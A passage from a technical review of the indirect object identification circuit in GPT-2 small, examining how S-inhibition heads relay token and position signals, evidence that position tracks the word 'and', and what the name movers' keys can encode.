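The values mattered most, so the second hop is mainly value composition. Of the four heads that act through the values, two attend from S2 to S1 and two from S2 to S1+1. This split is how Wang and colleagues discovered the two routes.

The effects through the keys were smaller and also involved the three fuzzy heads. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also to words in between. Head 5.8 gives S1+1 more attention than any token except the first, but still less than 0.1. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and to tokens before S1. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the position signal that the other heads write. This would help the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 without supplying much of what those heads copy.

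Heads 0.1 and 3.0 have the opposite effect through the keys. Replacing their output along that path increased the logit difference, which suggests that they slightly reduce the S-inhibition heads' attention to S2 while providing some of the information those heads need from it. Wang and colleagues offer no explanation. The effect through the values is larger, so both heads help on balance.

### Removing one class at a time

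Path patching shows which links exist. To measure how much the task depends on each class of heads, Wang and colleagues also knocked out whole classes inside the isolated circuit, with every head outside it held at its average. The intact circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1, compared with 3.56 for the full model. The table gives the score with a class entirely off and with only one of its heads left on.

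| Class | Whole class off | One head left on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |
| Previous token | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |
| Induction | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |
| S-inhibition | 0.24 | 8.10: 1.01; 7.9: 0.92; 8.6: 0.86; 7.3: 0.43 |

The circuit needs both routes from S1 to S2 to perform well. It loses about four fifths of its score without the duplicate token heads and more than two thirds without the induction heads. Removing the previous token heads does somewhat less damage than removing the induction heads that depend on them.

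Head 0.10 alone restores more than head 3.0 alone, even though its attention is diffuse and it fails on random tokens. The fuzzy induction heads contribute less. Turning off both negative name movers raised the score to 4.07. From that baseline, removing head 5.9 lowered the score to 3.33, and removing head 5.8 lowered it to 3.83.

### Locating the position signal

The S-inhibition heads' output contains a token signal and a position signal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal originates in the duplicate token and induction heads, because both groups' attention patterns at S2 depend on where S1 is. They tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from two kinds of prompt.

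Altering the position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Replacing the repeated name with a different one in the same places produced less than 8% of the drop from patching those heads.

The heads at S2 therefore supply nearly all the position signal, and the names in their outputs hardly matter. The S-inhibition heads still pass on which name is repeated. They probably get the name directly from S2, because the token there is "John" and they can copy it without the duplicate token or induction heads.

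Wang and colleagues patched the two groups together, so the 88% doesn't show how much of the signal comes through each group. They also replaced whole outputs, which reach the S-inhibition heads' keys and values as well as other components. The 88% therefore doesn't measure the value path alone, although the path patching results make the values the most likely channel.

Wang and colleagues describe this kind of communication as the use of pointers. In computing, a pointer is a stored address that gives the location of some data without containing the data. Here, the address of S1, the wrong answer, reaches END. Because there are only two candidates, avoiding S1 leaves "Mary", so the name "Mary" never has to pass through S2.

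Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found direct support for the pointer reading. They replaced the output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a fixed vector from the model's weights, scaled by a number they chose. That number determined whether head 9.9 attended less to the first name or to the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The vector contained no information from the prompt, so it could select a name by its place in the order but not by its identity.

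### Checking the links in the weights

Wang and colleagues listed checks they had not made. They wanted to test whether the QK matrix of the duplicate token heads detects identical tokens, and to confirm the induction heads' copying and key composition in the parameters. Later work has covered part of this.

Franco and Crovella split each head's QK matrix into 64 independent pairs of directions, each with one direction for the query and one for the key, and recorded which pairs accounted for the attention score on 256 IOI prompts. Head 3.0 used a broad set of pairs, as one would expect from a head that tests whether two tokens are identical, since tokens can differ in many dimensions. Head 4.11 relied mainly on a single pair, which fits a head that only has to detect that one token directly follows another.

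Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained a decomposition of each of the 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 simple components. Each component reads one direction, writes another and is active only at certain tokens. When they traced the Mary-and-John sentence through these components, they found that one in head 3.0, which fires mainly on "John", contributed most to the attention from S2 to S1. Deleting it from the query and key weights largely removed that attention. A different component wrote a signal at repeated tokens. It ranked first in a test on random sequences, each followed by a shuffled copy so that a head couldn't score well just by attending a fixed distance back.

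Cao and colleagues found that head 4.11's attention from "went" to "John" depends partly on components for names and for words that follow names, so the head is not purely positional, at least at this point in the sentence. Its output fed a component of 5.5 that fires on words that follow a name, and deleting the matching query and key components of 5.5 removed the induction pattern entirely. This confirms the route, but a general "after a name" component can't explain why 5.5 prefers the word after "John", because "and" also follows a name in the example. Cao and colleagues did not find a component that represents "after John" specifically, but they suggest that a finer decomposition might.

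Two studies measured the links from the weights alone, without running any prompts. Merullo and colleagues used the composition score, which is high when one matrix writes strongly in the directions that the next one reads:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads. Splitting the output side of head 3.0 into 64 components revealed two that were far more strongly connected to S-inhibition head 7.9 than the rest. These two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well on long random sequences. The same method found no component that stood out in the link from head 4.11 to the keys of head 5.5.

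Yamagiwa and colleagues instead measured how much the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to overlaps with the space that another head reads from, regardless of the size of the weights. The results were nearly the reverse. Some of the strongest links in the model ran from previous token heads, including 4.11, to the keys of induction heads. None of the 20 strongest links into values ran from a duplicate token or induction head to an S-inhibition head.

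These findings are compatible if the two links use different numbers of dimensions. A previous token head has to convey the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which should take many dimensions, so the overlap is broad and no single direction dominates. A signal that a token has recurred needs very few dimensions, so it would appear as a couple of strong directions and hardly affect the overlap between whole spaces.

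Merullo et al. and Cao et al. both showed that head 3.0's output indicates whether a token has recurred, but neither tested whether that output also depends on where the token first appeared. The 88% result is still the best evidence about location information at this stage of the circuit.

### Why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2

Wang and colleagues said they did not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. Using path patching, they found no earlier head that has an important effect on these heads through their queries. But the replacement outputs came from three-name prompts that also end in "to", so the test couldn't detect anything in the query that reflects only this word and the grammar around it.

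Cao and colleagues found a query component in head 8.6 that fires on prepositions, such as the "to" at END. It pairs with a key component that fires on names and pronouns, more strongly when they have occurred before. Deleting this pair from the weights substantially reduced the attention from END to S2. According to Cao and colleagues, the key component receives input from the repetition signal of head 3.0 and the induction output of head 5.5. On this account, the head attends to a repeated name from a position where a name could come next.

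Consistent with this explanation, Wang and colleagues found that when they added a sentence that also repeated the IO name, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of that name as well as to S2. In a related intervention, Merullo and colleagues added head 3.0's repetition signal to the stream at one of the early names, where the model could not have produced it, or subtracted it there. This changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

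Repetition can't be the only criterion, however. Merullo and colleagues found that in ordinary web text the S-inhibition heads are active mainly in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items that need not have occurred twice. Franco and Crovella found that head 8.6 consistently used about six pairs of directions when it attended strongly to one token, so the single pair of components that Cao and colleagues deleted may be only part of the mechanism. Franco and Crovella also traced one of the inputs to 8.6 to head 2.8, which attends to the verb of giving and isn't in the published circuit.

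The findings on head 3.0 also conflict. Cao and colleagues report that it strengthens the key that draws 8.6 to S2, whereas path patching by Wang and colleagues indicates that its effect through the S-inhibition heads' keys is harmful. But the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues replaced the head's entire output and averaged over many prompts and all four S-inhibition heads, while Cao and colleagues followed one component into one head on one sentence. Cao and colleagues also did not examine three-name prompts, which would show whether the attention to S2 weakens when no name recurs, as their explanation predicts.

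Averaging over many prompts may hide differences in how the relay works from one prompt to another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the signals behind each head's attention one prompt at a time in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits depended strongly on which name came first, and the same heads received systematically different signals in different groups of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so some of the links they found may be stronger in one order than in the other.

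## What the relayed signal says: which name, and where

Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output. The token signal reduces the name movers' attention to "John" wherever the name appears, and the position signal reduces their attention to the place where "John" first appeared, whatever name is there.

In ordinary IOI prompts the two signals always agree, because the repeated name and its place lead to the same wrong answer. Separating them requires counterfactual prompts in which they disagree. The combined output of the four heads can be written as $h(r, o)$, where $r$ is the repeated name and $o$ is its place among the two early names. The token signal is the part of $h$ that changes with $r$ when $o$ is fixed, and the position signal is the part that changes with $o$ when $r$ is fixed. "Place" is still imprecise, because swapping two names in a sentence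 changes several things at once.

### Six datasets

Wang and colleagues built their counterfactual prompts from three changes, used alone or together. The first replaces both names with random ones but keeps their roles and positions. The second swaps the two early names, which inverts only the position signal. The third puts the IO name at S2, which inverts both signals because the repeated name is now "Mary" and its first occurrence is in the other position.

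They ran the model on each counterfactual prompt and patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads at END into the run on the original prompt. They used ordinary activation patching rather than path patching because the name movers, backup heads and negative name movers affect one another, and path patching would have frozen those interactions.

Let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1 if the repeated name is the original one, 0 if it is a random name and −1 if it is the IO name. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 if the repeated name stood in its original place and −1 if it stood in the other one. Wang and colleagues summarised their six results with a linear formula:

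$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

The table shows this for an original prompt with the names Mary, John, John. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, whatever names the counterfactual prompt contains.

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | $S_{\text{tok}}$ | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | Measured | Formula | Measured minus formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
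| Mary, John, John (unchanged) | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | 0 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| John, Mary, Mary | −1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John, Mary, John | 1 | −1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | 0 | −1 | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the model prefers "John" at odds of about 24 to 1, nearly as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary". The prompt is still "Mary and John … John", and the keys and values at the early names are the same. Only four vectors at END have changed, and the name movers now attend to S1 and copy "John".

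In the third and fourth rows the signals conflict, and the position signal has the larger effect both times. When the position signal marks John's place and the token signal marks the name "Mary", the model favors "Mary" over "John" by about 6 to 1. When the position signal marks Mary's place and the token signal marks "John", the model favors "John" by about 2.7 to 1.

A random name in the token signal doesn't steer the name movers away from any name in the original sentence, since "Bob" doesn't occur there. The results for random names should therefore fall about halfway between the other two, and they do. With the original position signal, the midpoint of 3.55 and 1.77 is 2.66, and the measured value is 2.45. With the inverted position signal, the midpoint is −2.08 and the measured value is −1.96.

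### How additive the signals are

The formula is exact only if each signal has the same effect regardless of the other. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 with the original token signal, 4.41 with a random one and 4.93 with an inverted one. Inverting the token signal lowers the difference by 1.78 with the original position signal and 2.17 with the inverted one. The effects are close to additive, though inverting either signal has a slightly larger effect when the other is also inverted.

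The errors in the last column average 0.28, or just under 8% of the baseline. Wang and colleagues report 7%. All six errors have the same sign, which suggests that the formula lacks a constant. Fitting one by least squares gives 0.28, leaves the two coefficients unchanged, and reduces the average error to 0.10. If so, something outside the two signals favours the IO name by about a quarter of a logit. A similar value, 0.24, remains in the isolated circuit when all four S-inhibition heads are off, although that was a different experiment.

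A later replication found almost no constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on a new set of prompts and fitted

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.048 + 2.005\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.768\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

The replication left out the random names, but that doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the constant in the original results stays at about 0.29 without those two rows. The main finding did replicate, since the position signal has 2.6 times the weight of the token signal in the replication and 2.3 times in the original.

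The benchmark also tested whether different heads carry different signals. It overwrote every subset of the four heads and scored each by the mean squared error between the resulting logit difference and the linear prediction. For the position signal, the best subset was heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with an error of 2.45. Replacing 7.9 with 8.10 gave almost the same error, 2.52. Overwriting any single head gave much larger errors, from 5.81 to 12.03. The position signal is therefore spread over several heads that partly duplicate one another. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.10, which is outside the best subset, can also control which place head 9.9 avoids.

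*MIB* assigns the token signal to head 8.10 with an error of 2.82, but this is weak evidence. In the linear formula, inverting the token signal changes the logit difference by only 1.54, so a patch with no effect would have a squared error of 2.4 where the signal should flip, and ordinary variation between prompts would add to that. An error of 2.82 is therefore hardly better than having no effect, and head 7.9 alone scored 2.80. For the position signal, the same calculation gives a squared error of 16, so an error of 2.45 there is a real success.

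### Four meanings of "position"

"Where John first stood" could mean any of the following:

1. **Absolute place.** S1 is at position 3 of the text.
2. **Distance.** S1 is six tokens before S2.
3. **Order.** S1 is the second of the two early names.
4. **Side of "and".** S1 comes after the word "and".

Swapping the early names changes all four, so the six datasets show that at least one of these properties matters, but not which.

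Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers rely on S1's absolute position by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer beginning but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. If the outputs steered attention away from an absolute position, such as position 3, then outputs from a prompt with five extra tokens at the start would have steered it away from position 8, which is the comma after "store" in the original prompt. The position signal would then have favoured neither name, and by the linear formula the logit difference would have dropped by about 2.3. So the name movers don't rely on S1's absolute position.

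From this result, Wang and colleagues expected most of the position signal to be about the distance between S1 and S2. They noted that others had already seen models do this kind of arithmetic with positions. But they said they had no complete answer, and the longer beginning hadn't changed the order of the names or which side of "and" they were on either.

Distance would also be harder for the name movers to use. They read from END, so they would need the distance from END to S1, which depends on how many words follow S2 as well. The distance between the mentions also doesn't determine which name to avoid. In the template where the two people "were working at the" office, a distance of nine tokens means the repeated name came first. In the template where they "were thinking about going to the" office, the same distance means it came second. The model would have to combine a distance signal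 with other information about the sentence, whereas order would work unchanged in every template.

Several later papers describe the signal in terms of order. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises its dominant part as an instruction not to attend to the first name, or not to attend to the second. *MIB* also treats position as first or second. This description fits everything in the six datasets, but so does one based on which side of "and" the name is on, because all 15 templates join the early names with that word.

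### Features for names before and after "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence for the fourth meaning. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small on the joint output of the layer's 12 attention heads, taken before the output matrix. They concentrated on layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. Their dictionary for that layer had 49,152 features.

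Kissane and colleagues ran IOI prompts through the model with the layer-5 output rewritten as a sum of features and a leftover error term, then set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active at S2 in at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Removing the error term had little effect, so the feature dictionary seems to have captured most of what mattered. The same three features stood out when they removed features only along the path into the S-inhibition heads' values.

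Kissane and colleagues interpreted the three features by looking at the texts that activated them most. All three were active on repeated tokens, and each depended on an earlier "and". Two of them mattered in S-first prompts and appeared to mark a token whose earlier copy came before "and". The third mattered in IO-first prompts and appeared to mark a token whose earlier copy came after "and". The most important features at S2 in layers 3 and 6 were similar. The researchers weren't looking for features of this kind, so it is less likely that they simply found what they expected.

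Labels based on top examples can be wrong, so the researchers tested the idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the whole attention output of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with the output from a counterfactual prompt, then scored the resulting logit difference on a scale where 100% is the untouched model and 0% is the model with those outputs set to zero.

One counterfactual prompt used new names and added filler text at the start and between S1 and S2. This changed the names' absolute positions and the distance between S1 and S2, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". This prompt kept 93% of the logit difference. The other changed only "and" to "alongside" and kept 43%.

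The table compares these two tests with those of Wang and colleagues. The results aren't on the same scale because Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads at END, a later stage of the relay.

| Test | Absolute place of S1 | Distance from S1 to S2 | Order | Side of "and" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the early names | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | 3.55 → −0.99 |
| Longer beginning | Changed | Same | Same | Same | 3.56 → 3.57 |
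| New names, longer beginning and filler between mentions | Changed | Changed | Same | Same | 93% kept |
| "and" → "alongside" | Same | Same | Same | No "and" | 43% kept |

The third row is strong evidence against distance, at least for layers 5 and 6. It doesn't cover the duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3, which kept their original output and could still supply some information about distance. None of these studies varied distance alone and patched the S-inhibition heads themselves.

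The fourth row is evidence against a pure order signal. "Mary alongside John" has the same names in the same order as "Mary and John", so a signal that contained only order should have kept nearly 100%.

### The remaining 43%

Kissane and colleagues concluded that the position signal depends solely on whether the name came before or after "and". Their results don't support "solely", because it isn't clear what makes up the remaining 43%.

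Setting the outputs of two whole layers to zero removes the position signal, but also the information that the token has occurred before and anything constant that later layers depend on. An "alongside" prompt still contains a repeated name, so it preserves both of these. They could account for the entire 43% even if the position information had disappeared completely, so the figure can't be read as 57% "and" and 43% order.

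Alternatively, some position information may have survived. The features could respond partly to other words that join two names, or the heads could transmit the order of the names in a way that doesn't involve "and". To distinguish these possibilities from the first, researchers could patch from "alongside" prompts with the early names swapped and compare the result with the 43%. The swap should lower the logit difference further if the surviving part includes order, but have no effect if it only marks repetition.

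Whether "alongside" is a fair control also depends on what else it changes. Kissane and colleagues tried five other replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Share of the logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

(The paper's main text rounds the "alongside" figure down to 43%.) The average over all six is 42%, so "alongside" is typical. Every replacement did more damage than changing the names, places and distance together.

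But none of these substitutes for "and" is neutral. "Mary and John went to the store" has two people as its subject. In "Mary alongside John went to the store", the second name belongs to a phrase that modifies the first, and "Mary, John went to the store" sounds as though someone is speaking to Mary. "Plus" is grammatically closest to "and" and did the least damage. So the damage might come partly from changing the grammatical relation between the names or making the sentence unusual, not just from losing the word "and".

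The patched run also mixes two sentence types. It still has "and" between the early names, so everything stored at those names reflects an "and" sentence, but the vectors at S2 come from an "alongside" sentence. GPT-2 might solve complete "alongside" prompts well, using a code for "before or after 'alongside'" that doesn't match the information stored at names around "and". If so, the drop to 43% would show that the code depends on the word, not that the model needs "and" to do the task. The model's logit difference on complete, unpatched "alongside" prompts would help settle this.

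### How "and" could carry the order

In S-first prompts, S1+1 is "and", so the induction heads could convey the order of the names by copying that word. Two features in layer 5 support this explanation. They mark a repeated token whose earlier occurrence was followed by "and", and they act through the S-inhibition heads' values, as the copying explanation requires.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same idea in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They also used sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, and replaced each MLP with a sparse approximation so that they could trace contributions exactly once the attention patterns were fixed. They compared the Mary-and-John sentence with its swapped version. In the S-first version, the second "John" activated an induction feature that raises the score of "and" as the next word.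 This doesn't help predict the actual next word, "gave", but it records that "and" followed the first "John". At END, another feature used this information to help retrieve a name that comes after "and", which is "Mary".

This supports the copying explanation well but does not fully test it. Ge and colleagues traced two sentences and called their own interpretation non-rigorous. A direct test would replace only the value that head 5.5 reads at S1+1 with one computed for another word.

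IO-first prompts need a different explanation, because S1+1 is then "went" or another word that follows the second name. The useful fact is that "and" came before the first "John". The stream at S1 can contain that fact because "and" is an earlier token. A duplicate token head could then copy it directly from S1 to S2, or an induction head could get it from S1+1 if a previous token head had first moved it there.

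The layer-3 feature fits the first of these routes once its label is corrected. Kissane and colleagues describe it as marking a repeated token that was previously followed by "and" or "or". In their examples, however, the conjunction comes before the earlier copy, as in "and Flores" or "or satellite", and their caption also mentions this. Duplicate token head 3.0 is in this layer and reads from S1, where the residual stream has no information about later tokens. Induction heads may therefore detect an "and" after the name, while duplicate token heads detect one before it. This is an inference that no experiment in these papers tests.

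Ge and colleagues found that the two name orders use completely different features, though mostly the same heads. In the IO-first version, "Mary" activated a feature for the central person or object in a text, and the repetition of "John" suppressed the feature that would have retrieved the name after "and". This agrees with the later finding of Franco, Rohr and colleagues and means that the linear formula averages over two somewhat different mechanisms.

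### Avoiding one name or seeking the other

With only two candidate names, avoiding one and seeking the other have the same effect on the logit difference. The six datasets therefore don't establish that the S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid, although the term "S-inhibition" implies this.

Kissane and colleagues found signs of both. They followed the path from the layer-5 features through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9's attention score for the second early name. The path lowered that score in IO-first prompts, where the second name is the wrong answer, and raised it in S-first prompts, where the second name is the right answer. So in both orders the path acts on the name after "and", which has a recognisable mark in its key, and only the sign of its effect changes. For S-first prompts, Kissane and colleagues' term "IO-boosting" is a better description than inhibition.

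They examined one path through three components. They couldn't extend the analysis to the S-inhibition heads' own output because their autoencoders for layers 7 and 8 reconstructed it too poorly, and the logit difference dropped noticeably when they used the reconstructions.

The token signal has the same ambiguity. When "Mary" replaces "John" as the repeated name in the counterfactual prompt, "John" also becomes the unrepeated one, so the signal could be directing attention away from "Mary" or towards "John". The first is more likely, because the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, where the token is the repeated name itself. A prompt with three early names would better test both signals. The name movers would split their attention between two names if the signal only directed them away from the third, but would favour one name if the signal directed them towards it.

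## What the keys of the early names can and cannot contain

The S-inhibition heads write at END, so they can change the name movers' queries but not their keys. Whether a changed query moves attention from "John" to "Mary" depends on how the keys at the two names differ. Wang and colleagues left these keys out of their study. They argued that because the IO name comes early, the name movers' keys there "likely do not contain much task-specific information". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

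1. Both early names come before S2.
2. A key depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.
3. To solve the task, the model has to know which name recurs, and S2 is the first token that reveals this.
4. So the keys at the early names contain little that matters for the task, and the queries are what needs explaining.

Steps 1 and 2 are facts about the prompts and the architecture. Step 3 is true but incomplete, because a head can use information about which name recurs only if it can distinguish the two names by their keys.

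### What the causal mask rules out

The causal mask is the rule that a head can't attend to later tokens. It leads to an exact result about the early names. Take two prompts that are identical up to the comma at position 8:

- When Mary and John went to the store, **John** gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to

The early "Mary" is the indirect object in one prompt and the repeated name in the other. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ and $y_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream vectors that enter layer $\ell$ at position $i$ in the two prompts. Then $x_i^{(\ell)} = y_i^{(\ell)}$ for every layer and every $i \le 8$. The proof is by induction on $\ell$.

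- **Input.** At layer 0 each vector is $\text{emb}(t_i) + p_i$. The tokens and positions match up to position 8, so the vectors do too.
- **From one layer to the next.** Suppose the vectors that enter layer $\ell$ match at positions 0 to 8. Layer normalisation and the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ act on each position separately, so the queries, keys and values match. A head's output at position $i$ is a sum over positions $j \le i$ only, so for $i \le 8$ every head adds the same vector in both prompts. The MLP also acts on each position separately. The vectors that enter layer $\ell + 1$ therefore match as well.

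The keys and values at "Mary" and at the first "John" are therefore the same in the two prompts, in every head of every layer. So when both continuations are equally common, no probe on these keys can predict better than chance which name will recur.

A key could still contain a prediction about who will act next. Perhaps the person named first does so more often in ordinary text, and GPT-2 may have learned to store that prediction. But the prediction would be the same in both prompts, so it would be wrong in one of them.

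The causal mask rules out less than the phrase "not task-specific" suggests. The second name's key can also contain information from more of the context than the first name's key, because more text precedes it.

| Information | Key at the first name | Key at the second name |
|---|---|---|
| The name itself | Possible | Possible |
| The token's position in the text | Possible | Possible |
| Whether "and" came just before | Possible | Possible |
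| That another name came earlier, and which | No earlier name exists | Possible |
| That another name will follow | Only as a guess | Only as a guess |
| Which of the two names will recur | Only as a guess | Only as a guess |

### Why the keys have to differ by place

A name mover's preference between the two names depends on $q_{\text{END}} \cdot (k_{\text{IO}} - k_{\text{S1}})/8$. If each key depended only on the name, so that $k = c(\text{name})$, the token signal could work, because a query that encodes "avoid John" can have a negative dot product with $c(\text{John})$ wherever John appears.

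If the keys of the early names encoded only the names themselves, the position signal would have no effect when averaged over random names. Let $e$ be the part of the query that depends only on where the repeated name first stood. In the example, it contributes $e \cdot (c(\text{Mary}) - c(\text{John}))/8$. If we swap the two names throughout the prompt, Mary becomes the repeated name. The repeated name still stands second, so $e$ is unchanged, but the contribution becomes $e \cdot (c(\text{John}) - c(\text{Mary}))/8$, which has the opposite sign.

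The position signal is the stronger of the two. Merullo and colleagues could steer head 9.9's attention away from either the first name or the second by scaling one fixed vector. This can work consistently across prompts only if the keys at first names differ from the keys at second names in some consistent direction.

Wang and colleagues' own results imply that the name movers' keys contain information about the names' positions. The circuit needs this information, but it isn't specific to the IOI task, since any text with two names has a first and a second one. In that sense, their sentence may be literally true.

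The attention formula doesn't settle what kind of "place" this is, but the work on the word "and" and a remark by Nanda in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* both bear on the question. Information about whether a name came first or second carries over between prompt formats in which the names have different absolute positions. This is evidence against the natural guess that the heads pass on a name's absolute position. *Positional kernels of attention heads* splits GPT-2 small's keys into a content part and a fixed part for each position. It treats the split as only a rough guide in later layers, where the model may have built its own position information, such as the number of the current sentence. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so the place information in their keys could plausibly take the form "second name" or "name after 'and'".

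### Why three-name prompts can't reveal it

Wang and colleagues path-patched the keys of the induction heads but not those of the name movers. The same test on the name movers would have missed position information, because the three-name prompts (p_ABC) keep the order of the names.

To see this, write each key as a name part plus a place part, $k = c(\text{name}) + p(\text{place})$. Replacing the key at "Mary" with the key at "Alice" from "When Alice and Bob went to the store" changes the attention score by

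$$\frac{q_{\text{END}} \cdot \big(c(\text{Alice}) + p(\text{first}) - c(\text{Mary}) - p(\text{first})\big)}{8} = \frac{q_{\text{END}} \cdot \big(c(\text{Alice}) - c(\text{Mary})\big)}{8}$$

The positional component cancels because both keys come from the first name in a prompt. A null result would have looked like evidence that the keys don't matter.

Other IOI experiments have the same limitation by design. *From Correlation to Cause* builds patching pairs that differ only in the names, with the order fixed, so that any effect can be attributed to the names. This is sensible for the paper's question, but it means the pairs can't be used to test the effect of changing the order.

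### Averaging the keys

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda did look at the keys, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They wanted a standard against which to judge sparse autoencoders, so they built dictionaries of features from labels that they already knew. They described each prompt by three attributes: the IO name, the S name, and the order of the two. They then approximated any internal vector $a(p)$ on prompt $p$ as an overall mean plus one vector for each attribute:

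$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

The vector for an attribute $i$ with value $v$ is a difference of averages:

$$u_{i,v} = \frac{1}{N_{i,v}} \sum_{k:\, a_i(p_k) = v} a(p_k) \; - \; \bar{a}$$

Here $a_i(p_k)$ is the value of the attribute in prompt $k$, and $N_{i,v}$ is the number of prompts in which it equals $v$. For example, the "IO-first" vector for head 9.9's key at the IO name is the average of that key over all IO-first prompts, minus its average over all prompts. Because the names vary freely, they average out, leaving whatever the IO-first keys have in common.

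Makelov and colleagues call the result a supervised feature dictionary. They computed one for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, at the relevant tokens. They fitted the vectors on 20,000 prompts and checked them on another 5,000, with names drawn from a pool of 216. The simple averages work because the three attributes vary almost independently in these prompts. For correlated attributes, they recommend a least-squares fit.

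With enough data, the method's vectors for an attribute shrink to zero exactly when no linear probe could predict the attribute better than always choosing its most common value. A clearly non-zero order vector in a key therefore means that the name's place in the order is linearly decodable from that key, though this alone doesn't show that the head uses it.

An early key can't encode whether its name is "IO" or "S", because that depends on which name is repeated later. Makelov and colleagues assigned these roles knowing how each sentence continues, and grouped the keys at IO names separately from those at S1. Within the IO group, the IO vector only identifies the current token, and the order vector distinguishes a first name from a second one. When interpreting autoencoder features, they note that the keys and values at these positions don't yet contain information about the repetition,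 and they label features there by the current name and its position.

They also checked whether name and place combine by addition, by fitting a more flexible dictionary in which each name has one vector for IO-first prompts and another for S-first prompts. The difference between a name's two vectors pointed in a similar direction to the general order difference, with a similarity well above the roughly 1/8 expected between random directions in 64 dimensions. So place seems to add roughly the same vector to every name. These results are averages over groups of heads and vector types and don't test the name movers' keys separately, but they support $k = c(\text{name}) + p(\text{place})$ as a reasonable approximation.

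### Splitting the attention score

Once both the query and the key are sums, their dot product is a sum too. Writing $v_i$ for the attribute vectors in the query at END and $u_j$ for those in the key, and counting the overall means as a fourth component, the attention score becomes

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{8} \approx \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} v_i \cdot u_j$$

This gives 16 terms, each the product of one kind of information in the query and one in the key. Unlike a probe, this expansion includes the query, so place information that the query ignores contributes nothing.

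Makelov and colleagues examined the scores from END to S1 and to IO. For head 10.0, most of the terms that involve attributes were close to zero. Three kinds were not:

- **S with S, at S1.** The repeated name in the query meets the same name in the key. This is the token signal at work.
- **Order with order, at both names.** This is the position signal.
- **IO with IO, at IO.** This term is negative, so it reduces attention to the correct name.

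The order term can favour the unrepeated name in both orders, even though no key contains any information about repetition. If IO-first and S-first prompts are equally common, the average key at a first name differs from the overall mean by some vector $d$, and the average key at a second name differs by $-d$. The order vector in the query is likewise $e$ in IO-first prompts and $-e$ in S-first prompts. In an IO-first prompt, the order term adds $e \cdot d/8$ to the score for "Mary" and subtracts the same amount from the score for "John". In an S-first prompt, "Mary" stands second, so her term is $(-e) \cdot (-d)/8$, which is also $e \cdot d/8$, and "John" again loses that amount. The order term therefore raises the score of the unrepeated name in both orders if $e \cdot d$ is positive.

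Head 10.0 has an unexpected negative IO term, which heads 9.6 and 9.9 lack. Makelov and colleagues traced the term to those two heads, which run one layer earlier and have already written "Mary" into the stream at END. Head 10.0's query picks this up, while the IO part of the S-inhibition heads' output contributes little. The identities of the two names therefore reduce 10.0's attention to both, and the head relies on their order to choose between them. Removing either the IO or the S information from its query changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The simplest explanation may be that head 10.0 attends less to any name already represented at END, whatever its role, but they did not test this.

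These results come close to a direct answer about the keys, with two reservations. First, the terms depend on the method used to fit the dictionary, and Makelov and colleagues found less sparse patterns with other methods. Second, their prompts don't separate several meanings of "place". All three templates begin "Then, [name] and [name]", so the first name always has the same absolute position and never follows "and". They report that the results also hold with shifted templates, which is evidence against absolute position but doesn't distinguish the order of the names from which side of "and" they are on.

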